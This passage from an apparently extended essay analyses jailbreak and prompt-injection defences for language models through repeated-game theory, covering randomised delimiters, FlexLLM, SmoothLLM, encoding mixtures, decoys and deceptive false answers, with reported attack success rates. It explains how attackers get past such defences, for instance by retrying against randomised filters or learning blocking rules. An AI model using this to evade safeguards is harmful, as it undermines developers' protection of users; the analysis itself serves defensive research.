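| Model | Queries | Without the Purple Agent | With it | Reduction |
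|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50 | 17.0 | 5.0 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 79.0 | 39.4 | 50% |
| Qwen-Plus | 100 | 31.0 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100 | 36.0 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20% |

The defence helped on every model, but on DeepSeek-V3 its relative benefit shrank as the attacker's budget grew. Han and Zhu call the defence precise because it blocked few prompts, about 19 per run at 200 queries. But those prompts all came from the attack search, so the figure does not measure how often the defence would block ordinary users.

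### Equilibrium among sampled prompts

Han and Zhu argue that the Purple Agent brings the conversation to a "local ε-equilibrium". Let v be the attacker's result with the current prompt, 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise, and let v̄ be the average result over nearby prompts drawn from some distribution. The condition is

v̄ ≤ v + ε, with v = 0.

This condition means that the current prompt and nearly all the prompts around it fail. It is a useful measure of how fragile a refusal is, but it is much weaker than a Nash equilibrium, in which no alternative would do better. Suppose that 1% of nearby prompts work. The average is then 0.01, so the condition holds for a small ε, but an attacker who tries 200 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding one that works.

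The defender can only estimate the average from a sample. If 100 sampled prompts all fail, the share of prompts that work could still be as high as 3%. The sample also comes from the defender's search, and a person or a different program might try prompts that this search would rarely generate.

Han and Zhu cite a map of the successful prompts as evidence of equilibrium. The prompts form dense clusters without the defence and isolated points with it. The blocking rule would produce much of this pattern by itself, because once a prompt has caused a jailbreak, the Purple Agent blocks everything close to it and later successes must lie further away. The isolated points are still jailbreaks, and with 200 queries on DeepSeek-V3, the guided search found one in about one in five attempts. That search did not account for the blocking rule. An attacker who studied the rule first, like the follower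 in a Stackelberg game, could do at least as well.

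## What a defence gives away each time it is used

An attacker can learn about a defence by watching it work, even if the developer publishes nothing. A refusal, a ban or a patch usually responds to something the developer detected, so it reveals something about what the developer can detect. A developer who never acts on this knowledge gives nothing away, but gets no protection from it. *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* (Gilpin and Sandholm, 2008) describes this as a trade-off between exploiting information for a short-term gain and concealing it to keep a long-term advantage.

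*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) recounts that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory in the 1960s, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players repeat the same zero-sum game many times. Chance picks one of several payoff tables at the start, and only one player, here the defender, learns which. After each round, each player sees what the other chose, but the attacker does not see the payoff. Both players care about their long-run average payoff.

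### A secret that loses its value when used

Suppose a developer has a detector that works on only one of two types of attack, and the attacker thinks it is equally likely to work on either. In each round, the developer points the detector at one type and the attacker uses one type. The developer scores 1 if the detector catches the attack and 0 otherwise.

| | Works on type 1: attacker uses type 1 / type 2 | Works on type 2: attacker uses type 1 / type 2 |
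|---|---|---|
| Point at type 1 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Point at type 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These payoffs come from a standard example in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018). In a single round, the developer should point the detector at the type it works on. The attacker has to guess, so the developer catches the attack with probability 1/2. But if the game is repeated, the attacker sees where the developer pointed the detector and uses the other type from then on, so the developer earns 1/2 once and nothing afterwards.

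The developer could instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin in every round. The detector then targets the attacker's type half the time, and works on that type half the time, so the developer earns 1/4 in every round. Both policies have earned the same total after two rounds, and concealment has earned more from the third round on.

If the developer knows which round is the last, it can toss a coin until then and use the detector properly in that round, because attackers will have no later round in which to exploit what they learn. Over ten rounds this raises the average from 0.25 to 0.275. Similar reasoning applies if one attack would do w times as much harm as an ordinary one and R ordinary rounds will follow it. Using the detector properly against that attack gains w/4 but loses 1/4 in each later round, so it is better than concealment if w is greater than R.

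### Revealing part of a secret

In another of Renault's examples, the defender does badly whether they reveal the secret or hide it. The defender chooses the top or bottom row and the attacker chooses a column. The two states, a and b, are equally likely.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

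An attacker who knows the state chooses the middle column in state a and the left column in state b, and the defender earns 0. If the defender ignores the state, the attacker faces the average of the two tables, in which both rows are (2, 2, 0). The attacker chooses the right-hand column, and the defender again earns 0.

The defender can earn 1 by revealing part of the secret. Before the first round it draws a row at random. In state a it draws the top row with probability 3/4, and in state b with probability 1/4. It then plays that row in every round. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees the top row believes that the state is a with probability

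(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4.

Weighting the tables by 3/4 and 1/4 gives a top row of (3, 1, 1), so the attacker cannot hold the defender below 1. If the bottom row is drawn, the attacker assigns probability 1/4 to state a. The weighted bottom row is then (1, 3, 1), so the defender again earns 1.

To see where 3/4 comes from, let p be the probability that the attacker assigns to state a, and let u(p) be the most that the defender can guarantee while ignoring the state. In the detector game the averaged table has p and 1 − p on its diagonal, and its value is u(p) = p(1 − p). In the three-column game,

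u(p) = min{4p, 4(1 − p), |4p − 2|}.

This function is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and has peaks of 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The attacker's belief starts at p = 1/2, where the defender does worst. The defender would prefer it to be 1/4 or 3/4.

It can bring this about with a suitable random signal. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to hold belief p₁ with probability λ₁, belief p₂ with probability λ₂, and so on. It can do so whenever these beliefs average to the original one, Σ λₛpₛ = p, by sending signal s in state a with probability λₛpₛ/p. In the example this is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4. The best the defender can achieve with such signals is

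cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), subject to Σ λₛpₛ = p.

This is the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it looks like a string stretched tightly over the curve.

| Attacker's belief in state a | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector game: hiding the secret | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Detector game: best signal | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
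| Three-column game: hiding the secret | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three-column game: best signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the detector game, u is already concave, so it equals its concave envelope and no signal helps. In the three-column game, the concave envelope is a straight line between the two peaks of u.

### The limit on what the defender can gain

Aumann and Maschler proved that cav u(p) is the value of the repeated game, so the defender cannot do better in the long run by any other means, such as releasing the secret a little at a time. The proof uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the attacker's possible beliefs after a round, weighted by their probabilities, average to the belief the attacker held before it. The expected sum of the squared changes in belief over the whole game is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4.

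A defender therefore cannot keep moving the attacker's belief by a noticeable amount. In all but a few rounds the belief hardly moves, which means that the defender is choosing almost as if it did not know the state, and so earns little more than u at the current belief. Averaging over the beliefs the attacker might end up with gives at most cav u(p). For a game of T rounds, Renault derives the bound

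v(T) ≤ cav u(p) + M · Σₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) / √T,

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and pₖ is the probability of state k. In the detector game the bound is 0.25 + 1/√T, so the developer's average is at most 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000. The advantage of knowing the state never grows as the game gets longer.

A mixed strategy limits what a defence reveals. If the defender always plays the top row in state a and the bottom row in state b, the attacker's belief moves from 1/2 to 0 or 1 in a single round. With the random draw, the belief moves only to 1/4 or 3/4 and stays there however long the attacker watches, because the defender keeps repeating the row it drew, whichever state holds.

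Renault also describes a strategy for an attacker who doesn't know the defender's strategy, which the attacker in this argument seems to need to update beliefs. It is based on a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956. The attacker tracks what the defender would have earned so far in each state and chooses columns that push down whichever running average is too high. In the detector game this holds the developer's long-run average to 1/4 in both states at once, so concealing the strategy doesn't help the developer in the long run.

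Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for a public service. Attackers also have secrets, such as which jailbreaks they know, and with private information on both sides the infinitely repeated game may have no value. In one of Renault's examples, one player can guarantee only −1/4, while the other can't hold that player's payoff below 0. Sorin and Zamir (1985) showed in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* that the game may also have no value if the informed player is unsure what the opponent believes, and a developer can rarely be sure what attackers believe. The long-run average payoff is also not the only reasonable goal. For a broad class of other long-run payoffs, Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved that the informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope, although the opponent may be unable to hold the informed player to that amount.

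A developer also faces many attackers at once. *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) examines an informed player with two opponents, who would do best to send a signal to one and reveal nothing to the other. The player cannot get the full value of both games, because the signal also informs the second opponent. Most attackers don't stay for thousands of rounds. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the single opponent with a series of short-lived ones. If each of them sees everything that happened before, Aumann and Maschler's result still holds. If they see the past imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more. A developer should therefore gain when attackers don't share what they find.

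### Replacing the secret

The developer in the detector game earns only 1/4 because its secret never changes. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) studies the same payoffs with a state that can change after each round. The state stays the same with probability r and switches otherwise, and both players know r. If r = 1/2, every round begins with a fresh secret, so the informed player can use it openly each time and earns 1/2. For r between 1/2 and 2/3, earlier researchers had found that the value is r/(4r − 1). At r = 2/3, where a secret lasts three rounds on average, the value is 0.4, still much more than the 1/4 from a permanent secret.

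In this range, the informed player's best strategy is to use the secret in full when the opponent's current guess about the state is wrong. When the guess is right, the player uses the secret only some of the time, with a probability that keeps the opponent indifferent between the two choices. Bressaud and Quas proved that this strategy remains optimal up to r ≈ 0.719 and fails at some r below 0.733. Nobody has a simple formula for the game's value from that point up to r = 1, even though the game has only two states and two choices.

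A developer could replace its secret by retraining a filter on different examples or by changing which signs of misuse it monitors for. Each replacement costs money, and it restores the advantage only if the new filter's weaknesses differ from the old one's.

### Refusals and patches as signals

In the two-filter game from earlier sections, the secret is the draw. If the developer draws a new filter for every request, a refusal that names the filter does no harm, because the next draw is independent of the last. But suppose the developer draws once per account, using filter A with probability 5/12, and then keeps that filter. An attacker tries attack 1 and gets a refusal. Filter A blocks attack 1 with probability 0.9 and filter B with probability 0.3, so the probability that the account has filter A rises from 42% to

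(5/12 × 0.9) / (5/12 × 0.9 + 7/12 × 0.3) ≈ 68%.

The attacker's best next move is attack 2, which now succeeds 61% of the time. If the refusal had named the filter, the attacker would have known which attack to use, and the next attempt would have succeeded 77% of the time on average. If the developer had drawn again, the rate would have stayed at 45%. A plain refusal therefore gives away about half as much as one that names the filter. No wording can hide that a request failed, so removing the rest of the leak requires changing how often the developer draws.

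Vague refusals can hinder legitimate users. A programmer who learns that a cybersecurity filter stopped a request can rephrase it or apply for special access, but may give up after a bare refusal. Even the most informative notices are probably safe when the filter is the same for everyone and attackers already know it exists, because they confirm only what attackers could learn from a few test prompts.

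Patches can also reveal what the developer has noticed. For example, an attacker might use a different jailbreak on each of two accounts. If the developer patches only one, the attacker learns that monitoring probably detected that jailbreak and may have missed the other, and so puts more effort into the other. A patch is weaker evidence of detection if the developer also patches weaknesses it finds in its own tests. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1/2 chance that monitoring detected a jailbreak. Within a month, the developer patches 3/4 of the jailbreaks it has detected in use and, through testing, 1/4 of the others. A patch in that month then raises the attacker's estimate only to 3/4, by the same arithmetic as in the three-column game.

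But at that rate a quarter of the jailbreaks known to the developer still work after a month. For serious misuse, leaving them open would do more harm than the less informative patches would prevent. The developer can make patches less informative with less harm by finding and fixing more weaknesses before anyone uses them, which increases the 1/4. It can also release patches in batches, so that attackers learn less from their timing.

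### Detectors held in reserve

A developer can also keep a detector from affecting any response that attackers see. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, propose this for classifiers such as spam filters, which attackers study by sending test inputs. They argue that designers focus too much on making a classifier hard to evade and too little on what attackers learn from evading it.

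In one illustration, each input has N features, each 0 or 1. The legitimate example in the training data is all 1s and the malicious one is all 0s. A strict classifier accepts an input only if every feature is 1. With ten features, a random input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, but an attacker who gets through has an exact copy of legitimate traffic. The developer can't retrain the classifier to block that copy without also blocking real users. A simple classifier that checks only one feature accepts half of all random inputs. However, an accepted input could be any of 512, and only one of those matches the legitimate example, so the developer can usually find another feature that separates the attack from normal use.

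Tests on two synthetic datasets and one CAPTCHA dataset showed the same pattern. Compared with ordinary classifiers, strict ones lowered the attack success rate by 0.46 on average, but the share of attacks that a model of the legitimate training data failed to separate from real traffic rose by 0.49.

Sethi and colleagues also tested a classifier that randomised its answers when it was unsure. This reduced the success of attacks by 22.9% on average. Attackers regained 16.7% by sending each test input five times and trusting only those that the classifier accepted every time. They could still learn about what the classifier accepts, but needed more queries to do so.

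They therefore suggest leaving some informative features out of the deployed classifier. A second classifier, trained on those features, checks the traffic in the background but never affects a reply, so however many test inputs attackers send, they will conclude that the hidden features don't matter. In an example with two features, one of them hidden, an attack that evades the deployed classifier has a 50% chance of landing where the two classifiers disagree, which exposes the attack. The method helps the developer notice the attack and keeps the hidden features available for retraining, but it does not prevent the attack.

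A developer of a language model could do something similar by running an extra classifier over stored conversations. In the detector game's terms, the classifier reveals nothing until the developer acts on it. Once the developer bans every account the classifier flags, attackers can compare the banned accounts with the surviving ones and start to work out what it detects. The developer could act only on the most serious cases, in line with the rule that w should exceed R, or delay these bans and mix them with others. It could also use the flagged conversations to train the next public filter, though attackers can then probe that filter. All of these options suit harms that build up over many requests, but a detector that only monitors conversations is of little use if one answer can cause a disaster.

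Sethi and colleagues argue that the design respects Kerckhoffs's principle, because attackers may know all the features and are misled only about which ones matter. That argument seems weak to the extent that the scheme stops working once an attacker learns which features the developer has held back. Replacing the chosen features also takes longer than making a new random draw.

### Using, disclosing or keeping a vulnerability

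An attack can reveal a vulnerability to the other side, just as a patch can. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models two countries that run the same vulnerable software. Each may discover the vulnerability at any time, without knowing whether the other has. A country that knows of it can attack, disclose it with a patch, or stockpile it for later. An attack reveals the vulnerability with some probability, because the victim may capture the attacking code and use it in return. A patch reveals it too, because the other side can study the patch and build an attack before every machine has the update.

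Bao and colleagues represent each player's uncertainty as the probability that the opponent already knows about the vulnerability, and update it after every action. They solve the zero-sum game by working backwards from the last round. Earlier models allowed each player a single choice between attacking and disclosing, and under one of them, at least one player should always attack. With several rounds, the best strategies are more varied.

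In one example, player 1 gains 1 per round from attacking and player 2 gains 20. Player 2 captures an attack with probability 0.9, and player 1 with probability 0.2. After a disclosure, player 1 can repair 90% of its machines in a round, and player 2 only 10%. Player 1's best plan is to disclose the vulnerability, repair its own machines and attack two rounds later. By then player 2 is still largely exposed, and capturing the attack would do it little good because player 1 has repaired most of its machines. If the game lasts only one round, player 2 attacks and player 1 patches. Bao and colleagues observe that short games make players more aggressive. This is consistent with the detector game, where a secret is worth using openly only when few rounds remain.

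In another case, player 1 is much better than player 2 at finding the vulnerability, and both players do best to disclose it without attacking. This result depends on both a chance of attacks being captured and fast patching. Both players attacked until the end when Bao and colleagues set the probability of capture to zero, and player 1 attacked when they slowed player 2's patching. They also prove that once one player has disclosed, the other should attack as soon as it can, because its attacks no longer reveal anything.

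A replay of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems that found, exploited and patched flaws in one another's software, tested the model. The team Shellphish had come third with 254,452 points, using every exploit and patch immediately. With the model choosing its actions, it would have scored 268,543, enough for second place and another $250,000 in prize money. The replay kept the other teams' actions unchanged, so it doesn't test how well the strategy would work against opponents who respond to it. Part of the gain may also have had little to do with secrecy, because the model withdrew some patches when the availability they lost outweighed the protection they gave.

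The setting differs from a language-model service, where the developer does not attack its users and can usually update a hosted model for everyone at once. The attacker's problem is more similar. If monitoring detects a jailbreak in 5% of uses and a patch follows at once, the jailbreak will last for 20 uses on average. An attacker who expects this should save it for the requests that matter most, so the developer may not see it until then.

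Bao and colleagues look only for pure strategies, so their model has no equivalent of the partial signal in the three-column game. They also assume that each player's skills are public. A player could pretend to be weak by never attacking, but Bao and colleagues leave such deception to future work.

### Misleading the attacker

Wu and colleagues consider deception in an extension of their game of disguised requests. In the basic game, the attacker looks for the disguise that the defence detects least often, and the defender has to spread its budget over all the disguises. In the extension, the defender misleads the attacker about where the defence is weak. For example, it could appear to accept a harmful request but return a harmless and useless answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker might mistake this answer for an ordinary hallucination, a false statement made up by the model.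 The attacker then concludes that the disguise gets past the filter and keeps using it, and the defender concentrates its effort on that disguise.

A defender who knows which disguise the attacker will use needs only one unit of effort to protect an intent completely, and should cover the most likely intents first. If p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … are the probabilities of the intents and the budget c is a whole number, the attacker's success rate is

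J = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_c).

With 20 equally likely intents, 20 skills and a budget of 10, the defender can protect half of the intents completely, and the attacker's success rate falls from 0.975 to 0.5. This rate no longer depends on the number of disguises, so attackers who combine skills in pairs, which gives them 190 disguises, would still succeed only half the time. A budget of 20 would stop every attack.

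Wu and colleagues' proof that the defence is optimal assumes that the attacker believes the false signal. An attacker who suspects a trap and avoids the disguise that looks weakest always succeeds, because the defender has devoted no resources to the other 19. An attacker who ignores the signal and picks a disguise at random succeeds with probability 0.975, as in the basic game.

If a share β of attackers fall for the trap and the rest avoid it, the overall success rate is

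0.5β + (1 − β) = 1 − 0.5β.

This is below 0.975 if β is more than 5%. On these numbers, deception is worthwhile even if nine out of ten attackers see through it, since the success rate is then 0.95. The threshold is so low because the basic defence hardly works when the defender must cover every disguise. A developer whose ordinary defence stopped half of all attacks would at best break even by diverting the whole budget to a trap, and only if every attacker believed it.

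Repeated-game theory gives a reason to expect β to fall over time. Attackers who know that a developer may plant false weaknesses will allow for this, and by Bayes' rule their beliefs can't be wrong in the same direction on average. If every apparent weakness is a trap, attackers who see one have a reason to try something else. To keep the signal believable, the developer would have to leave some apparent weaknesses real, which would let some attacks through. The misled-attacker theorem therefore describes attackers who have not yet understood the defence, and its result is not an equilibrium in the usual sense.

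The experiments of Wu and colleagues estimate how much a developer would gain if the deception worked perfectly, but do not test whether attackers would be deceived. The attack program first tried each skill on each intent. Instead of giving it false answers, the experimenters then forced it to use the combinations against which the defence had performed best. Its success rate fell by 71.1% against GPT-3.5, which would take it from 0.45 to about 0.13, and by 40.4% against GPT-4, which would take it from 0.52 to about 0.31. On two newer models, Llama 4 and GPT-4.1, and two sets of harmful requests, the reductions ranged from 41.0% to 65.6%. Even when confined to its least effective combinations, the attack program kept a substantial share of its successes.

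How easily an attacker could spot a false answer depends on the task. An attacker who asks for code can run it, but one who asks about a laboratory procedure may not discover the error for weeks. Deception could be most useful where errors take this long to discover. An attacker can also repeat a request, as in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, and compare the answers. Invented details that change each time would reveal the deception, so the developer would need false answers that are consistent across accounts as well as plausible and harmless.

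### The cost to honest users and outside testers

Wu and colleagues' payoff does not account for honest users, but a defence that misleads attackers will also mislead some honest users. Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 attacks and 999 harmless requests. If the service gives a plausible but false answer to every flagged request, more than half of those answers go to honest users.

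A wrong refusal is annoying, but the user knows about it and can rephrase the request or look elsewhere. A user who gets a false answer may act on it, which could cause serious harm if a nurse is asking about a dangerous dose or an engineer is asking how an attack on their own network works. In the earlier defender's payoff, the cost F of each error would be much higher than for a refusal, so the developer could tolerate far fewer errors. Users who learned that the service sometimes gives false answers on purpose might also trust its correct answers less. Sethi and colleagues raise a milder version of this objection to classifiers that randomise their answers. If a classifier gives the correct answer with probability 0.8, it is wrong for a fifth of normal users even when nobody is attacking.

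Outside testers send the same kinds of requests as attackers, so they would get the false answers too. Testers who believed these answers would report weaknesses that don't exist, and the developer would have to sort these reports from the real ones. Testers who recognised the answers as false might count them as successful defences and rate the service as safer than it is against an attacker who avoids the trap. The developer could switch the deception off for testers it trusts, but they would then be testing a different system from the one attackers face. Independent researchers without such an arrangement could not tell whether a useless answer came from a trap or from a model that didn't know.

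Some decoys avoid most of these drawbacks because honest users have no reason to touch them. Sethi and colleagues mention fake accounts that researchers ran on Myspace and Twitter to collect messages from spammers. To detect prompt injection, a developer could give a model access to a fake password that no legitimate task requires, and treat any attempt to send it elsewhere as a sign of an attack. An attacker who learns of the fake password can avoid it, but the developer can replace it in seconds.

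## Randomised defences for language models, and attackers who try again

In the two-filter example, the defender picks a filter at random. Researchers have also built and tested defences that randomise how a service assembles its prompts, the model's settings, or the characters in a user's prompt. With any of these defences, an attacker who fails can usually send the same prompt again, and it may succeed on a new random draw.

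### Random markers around untrusted text

When a model summarises a document, the service joins the developer's instructions and the document into one text. Many developers put markers, such as brackets, before and after the document and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can get past this defence much more easily.

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which changes the markers around untrusted text with every request. The program randomly picks a pair of markers from a list and places the untrusted text between them. It then randomly picks one of several templates for the developer's instructions, fills in the chosen markers, and sends the whole text to the model. This adds about 0.06 milliseconds to each request.

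Suppose the list has n pairs and the attacker knows all of them. The attacker guesses a pair, and a correct guess always succeeds. A wrong guess still succeeds with some probability, which averages P̄ over the list. The attack success rate is then

P = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · P̄.

The rate is 5.95% with 100 pairs and P̄ = 5%, and about 1.1% with 1,000 pairs and P̄ = 1%. If the developer always used one pair and the attacker knew it, n would be 1 and every attack would succeed, so the first few dozen pairs help a great deal. After that, better markers help more than extra ones, because even an unlimited number of pairs would lower the 5.95% only to 5%.

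Wang and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into the markers. They wrote 100 pairs of markers, kept the 20 that let through fewer than 20% of a set of strong attacks, and had a language model write variations of the best ones over several rounds. This produced 84 pairs with an average breach rate of at most 5%. Long markers with explicit labels worked best.

They then ran 1,200 prompt injections of 12 kinds, five times each, against a program that summarises text. The success rate was just under 2% on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (1.83% on GPT-3.5), about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and about 8% on Llama 3.3. One kind of attack succeeded 33.4% of the time on Llama. The wording of the instructions also mattered a lot. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five templates and 95% with the worst.

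None of these attacks targeted particular markers, so the results mainly show how well the markers work when the attacker doesn't know them. A single good pair, used every time and kept secret, might have done about as well. The random draw should matter against an attacker who has learned the list, but Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

If a pair of markers leaks in an answer from the model, that pair stays on the list and an attacker can use it later. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair for every request from the time, the session's identifier and a fresh random number, so a leaked pair is useless afterwards. On Llama 3.3, this lowered one newer attack's success rate from 88% to 38%, with 100 attempts against each version. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, a difference that could be due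 to chance.

Fresh markers may not have caused the improvement on Llama. The attack was a fixed text that didn't use any leaked markers, and the model revealed none in those runs, so reusing old pairs can't have helped it. The new markers also look different from the old ones, and the model may follow them more reliably for that reason. Another attack got the model to reveal its markers every time, under both versions.

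Fixed markers have done badly against adaptive attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that an adaptive search beat a defence based on special delimiters more than 95% of the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with over 20,000 attacks from a program that learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a defence that used ordinary program code to check the model's answers allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Random markers also work only if the model follows them, so a persistent attacker would probably get past them too.

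### Changing the model's settings

In computer security, a moving-target defence keeps changing a system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) applies this idea for developers who rent a model from another company and can't retrain it. These developers can still change the model's system prompt and the settings that control how it picks each next word. Raising the temperature makes the model pick unlikely words more often, and other settings limit how many candidate words it considers.

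The method first tests many combinations of settings on a set of harmful prompts. It gives each combination a probability based on the results and adds some similar combinations. When a user sends a request, the service draws one combination and one of several rephrased system prompts that did well in testing.

Chen and colleagues tried this on five small open models with four kinds of jailbreak. Only Dolphin was very vulnerable to begin with, and its average attack success rate fell from 33% to 15%. The rate fell from 9% to 3% on Vicuna and from 3% to 1% on Llama 2. Attacks on the other two models failed even without the defence.

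A second test suggests that the random draw contributed little. On Dolphin, attacks succeeded 49% of the time when the service drew its settings purely at random, 51% with one fixed combination, and 15% with the full method. The figures for Vicuna were 13%, 12% and 3%. The improvement must therefore come mostly from the choice of settings and system prompts, and using the best combination every time might work just as well. The published algorithm also makes it hard to tell which settings the method favours, because it gives a lower probability to those that led to refusals, which seems backwards for a defence.

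### Voting over altered copies

Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters that a computer finds by trying many possibilities. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on the observation that these strings usually stop working if a few characters change. The defence makes N copies of each prompt and changes a random q% of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate check marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The service takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

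Let α be the probability that an altered copy gets a harmless answer. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8, an attack succeeds 20% of the time against one altered copy but only 0.6% of the time against ten. If α is 0.4, voting makes things worse. The attack succeeds 60% of the time against one copy, 63% against ten and 97% against a hundred.

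To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its string change. In their attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, of which about nine fall in the string. If five changes are enough to break the attack, it fails on nearly every copy.

Without a defence, one attack of this type succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Using two copies reduced these rates to about 14% and 3%, and using more than six brought both below 1%. The defence did less against an attack in ordinary language, probably because a persuasive sentence keeps its meaning after a few typing errors. It cut that attack's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

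Robey and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the original attack. But it still searched for a special string, and an attacker who understood the defence would more likely switch to ordinary language. Later defences change the prompt's wording or its representation inside the model, rather than its characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues) proposes a vote over reworded copies of the prompt. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, and combining the results at each step of the answer.

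Using altered copies of a prompt also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), SmoothLLM adds substantial delay and does not extend to instructions hidden in documents that a chatbot retrieves.

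The defence can use more computation in total than the attacker, because the attacker can find a string once and reuse it, while the developer has to run the defence on every request from every user. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computation, but they compare finding one string, which takes about 256,000 queries to a model, with defending one request, which takes at most about 20. With ten copies of each request, the defence adds nine queries per request, so its extra queries pass 256,000 after about 28,000 requests. A large service might receive that many in a few minutes.

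### Drawing one defence or running them all

Random markers and FlexLLM make one random draw and run the model once. SmoothLLM makes a separate draw for each of many copies of the prompt and combines the results, so its output becomes more predictable as the number of copies grows. *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) combines several versions of a text without any random draw.

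One defence runs the model separately on three versions of any outside text. The first is plain, the second is in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), and the third is in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet. Models can decode both but are less likely to follow instructions written in them. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the service adds up the probabilities that the three runs give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. For a free-form answer, the model runs a fourth time to merge the three responses.

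The table shows results for GPT-4o. The first column gives the success rate of injections hidden in tables of data, and the second gives the score on mathematics questions in several languages. The row for a random draw is the average of the three versions, the result a service would get against these attacks if it picked one at random for each request.

| Version of the outside text | Injection success | Mathematics score |
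|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.8% | 53.1 |
| Base64 | 1.4% | 5.2 |
| Caesar cipher | 11.1% | 14.2 |
| One of the three at random | 16.4% | 24.2 |
| All three combined | 1.0% | 52.0 |

On both measures, running all three versions works far better than drawing one at random, but it takes three or four times as much computation. An attacker who resends an injection faces the same three versions, so only the randomness in the model's choice of words could change the outcome. Like the tests of random markers, these tests used a fixed set of attacks.

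### What repeated attempts achieve

In the running example, the best mixture limits the attacker to a 45% chance of success on any one request. An attacker who makes five independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%.

Whether a fixed filter would do better depends on what the attacker changes between attempts. Suppose an attacker has a single prompt, which filter A always blocks and filter B always allows. If the developer always runs filter A, the prompt never works. If the developer uses the mixture, which runs filter B on 7/12 of requests, the prompt works 58% of the time on the first attempt and 98.7% of the time within five. But an attacker who writes a new prompt each time can also get past a fixed filter. If the developer always runs filter B and attack 1 succeeds 70% of the time, at least one of five new prompts would succeed 99.8% of the time.

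Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, make the argument for the first kind of attacker. They call the effect the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, and each run is independent, it is right every time in N runs with probability

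pᴺ ≤ p.

Suppose the developer instead makes one random draw and uses it for every input. On the first attempt, this fixed defence is right as often, on average, as one that makes a new draw each time. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating that input.

How much an attacker gains by repeating an attack depends on how the defence's errors are spread across inputs. If a classifier is right with probability 0.9 on every input, it blocks all of ten attempts only 35% of the time. If it is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, its average accuracy is the same, but repeating an input makes no difference. The majority vote in SmoothLLM brings a defence closer to this second case. Against an attack with α = 0.8, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time if the service uses one altered copy, but only 6% of the time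 if it votes over ten.

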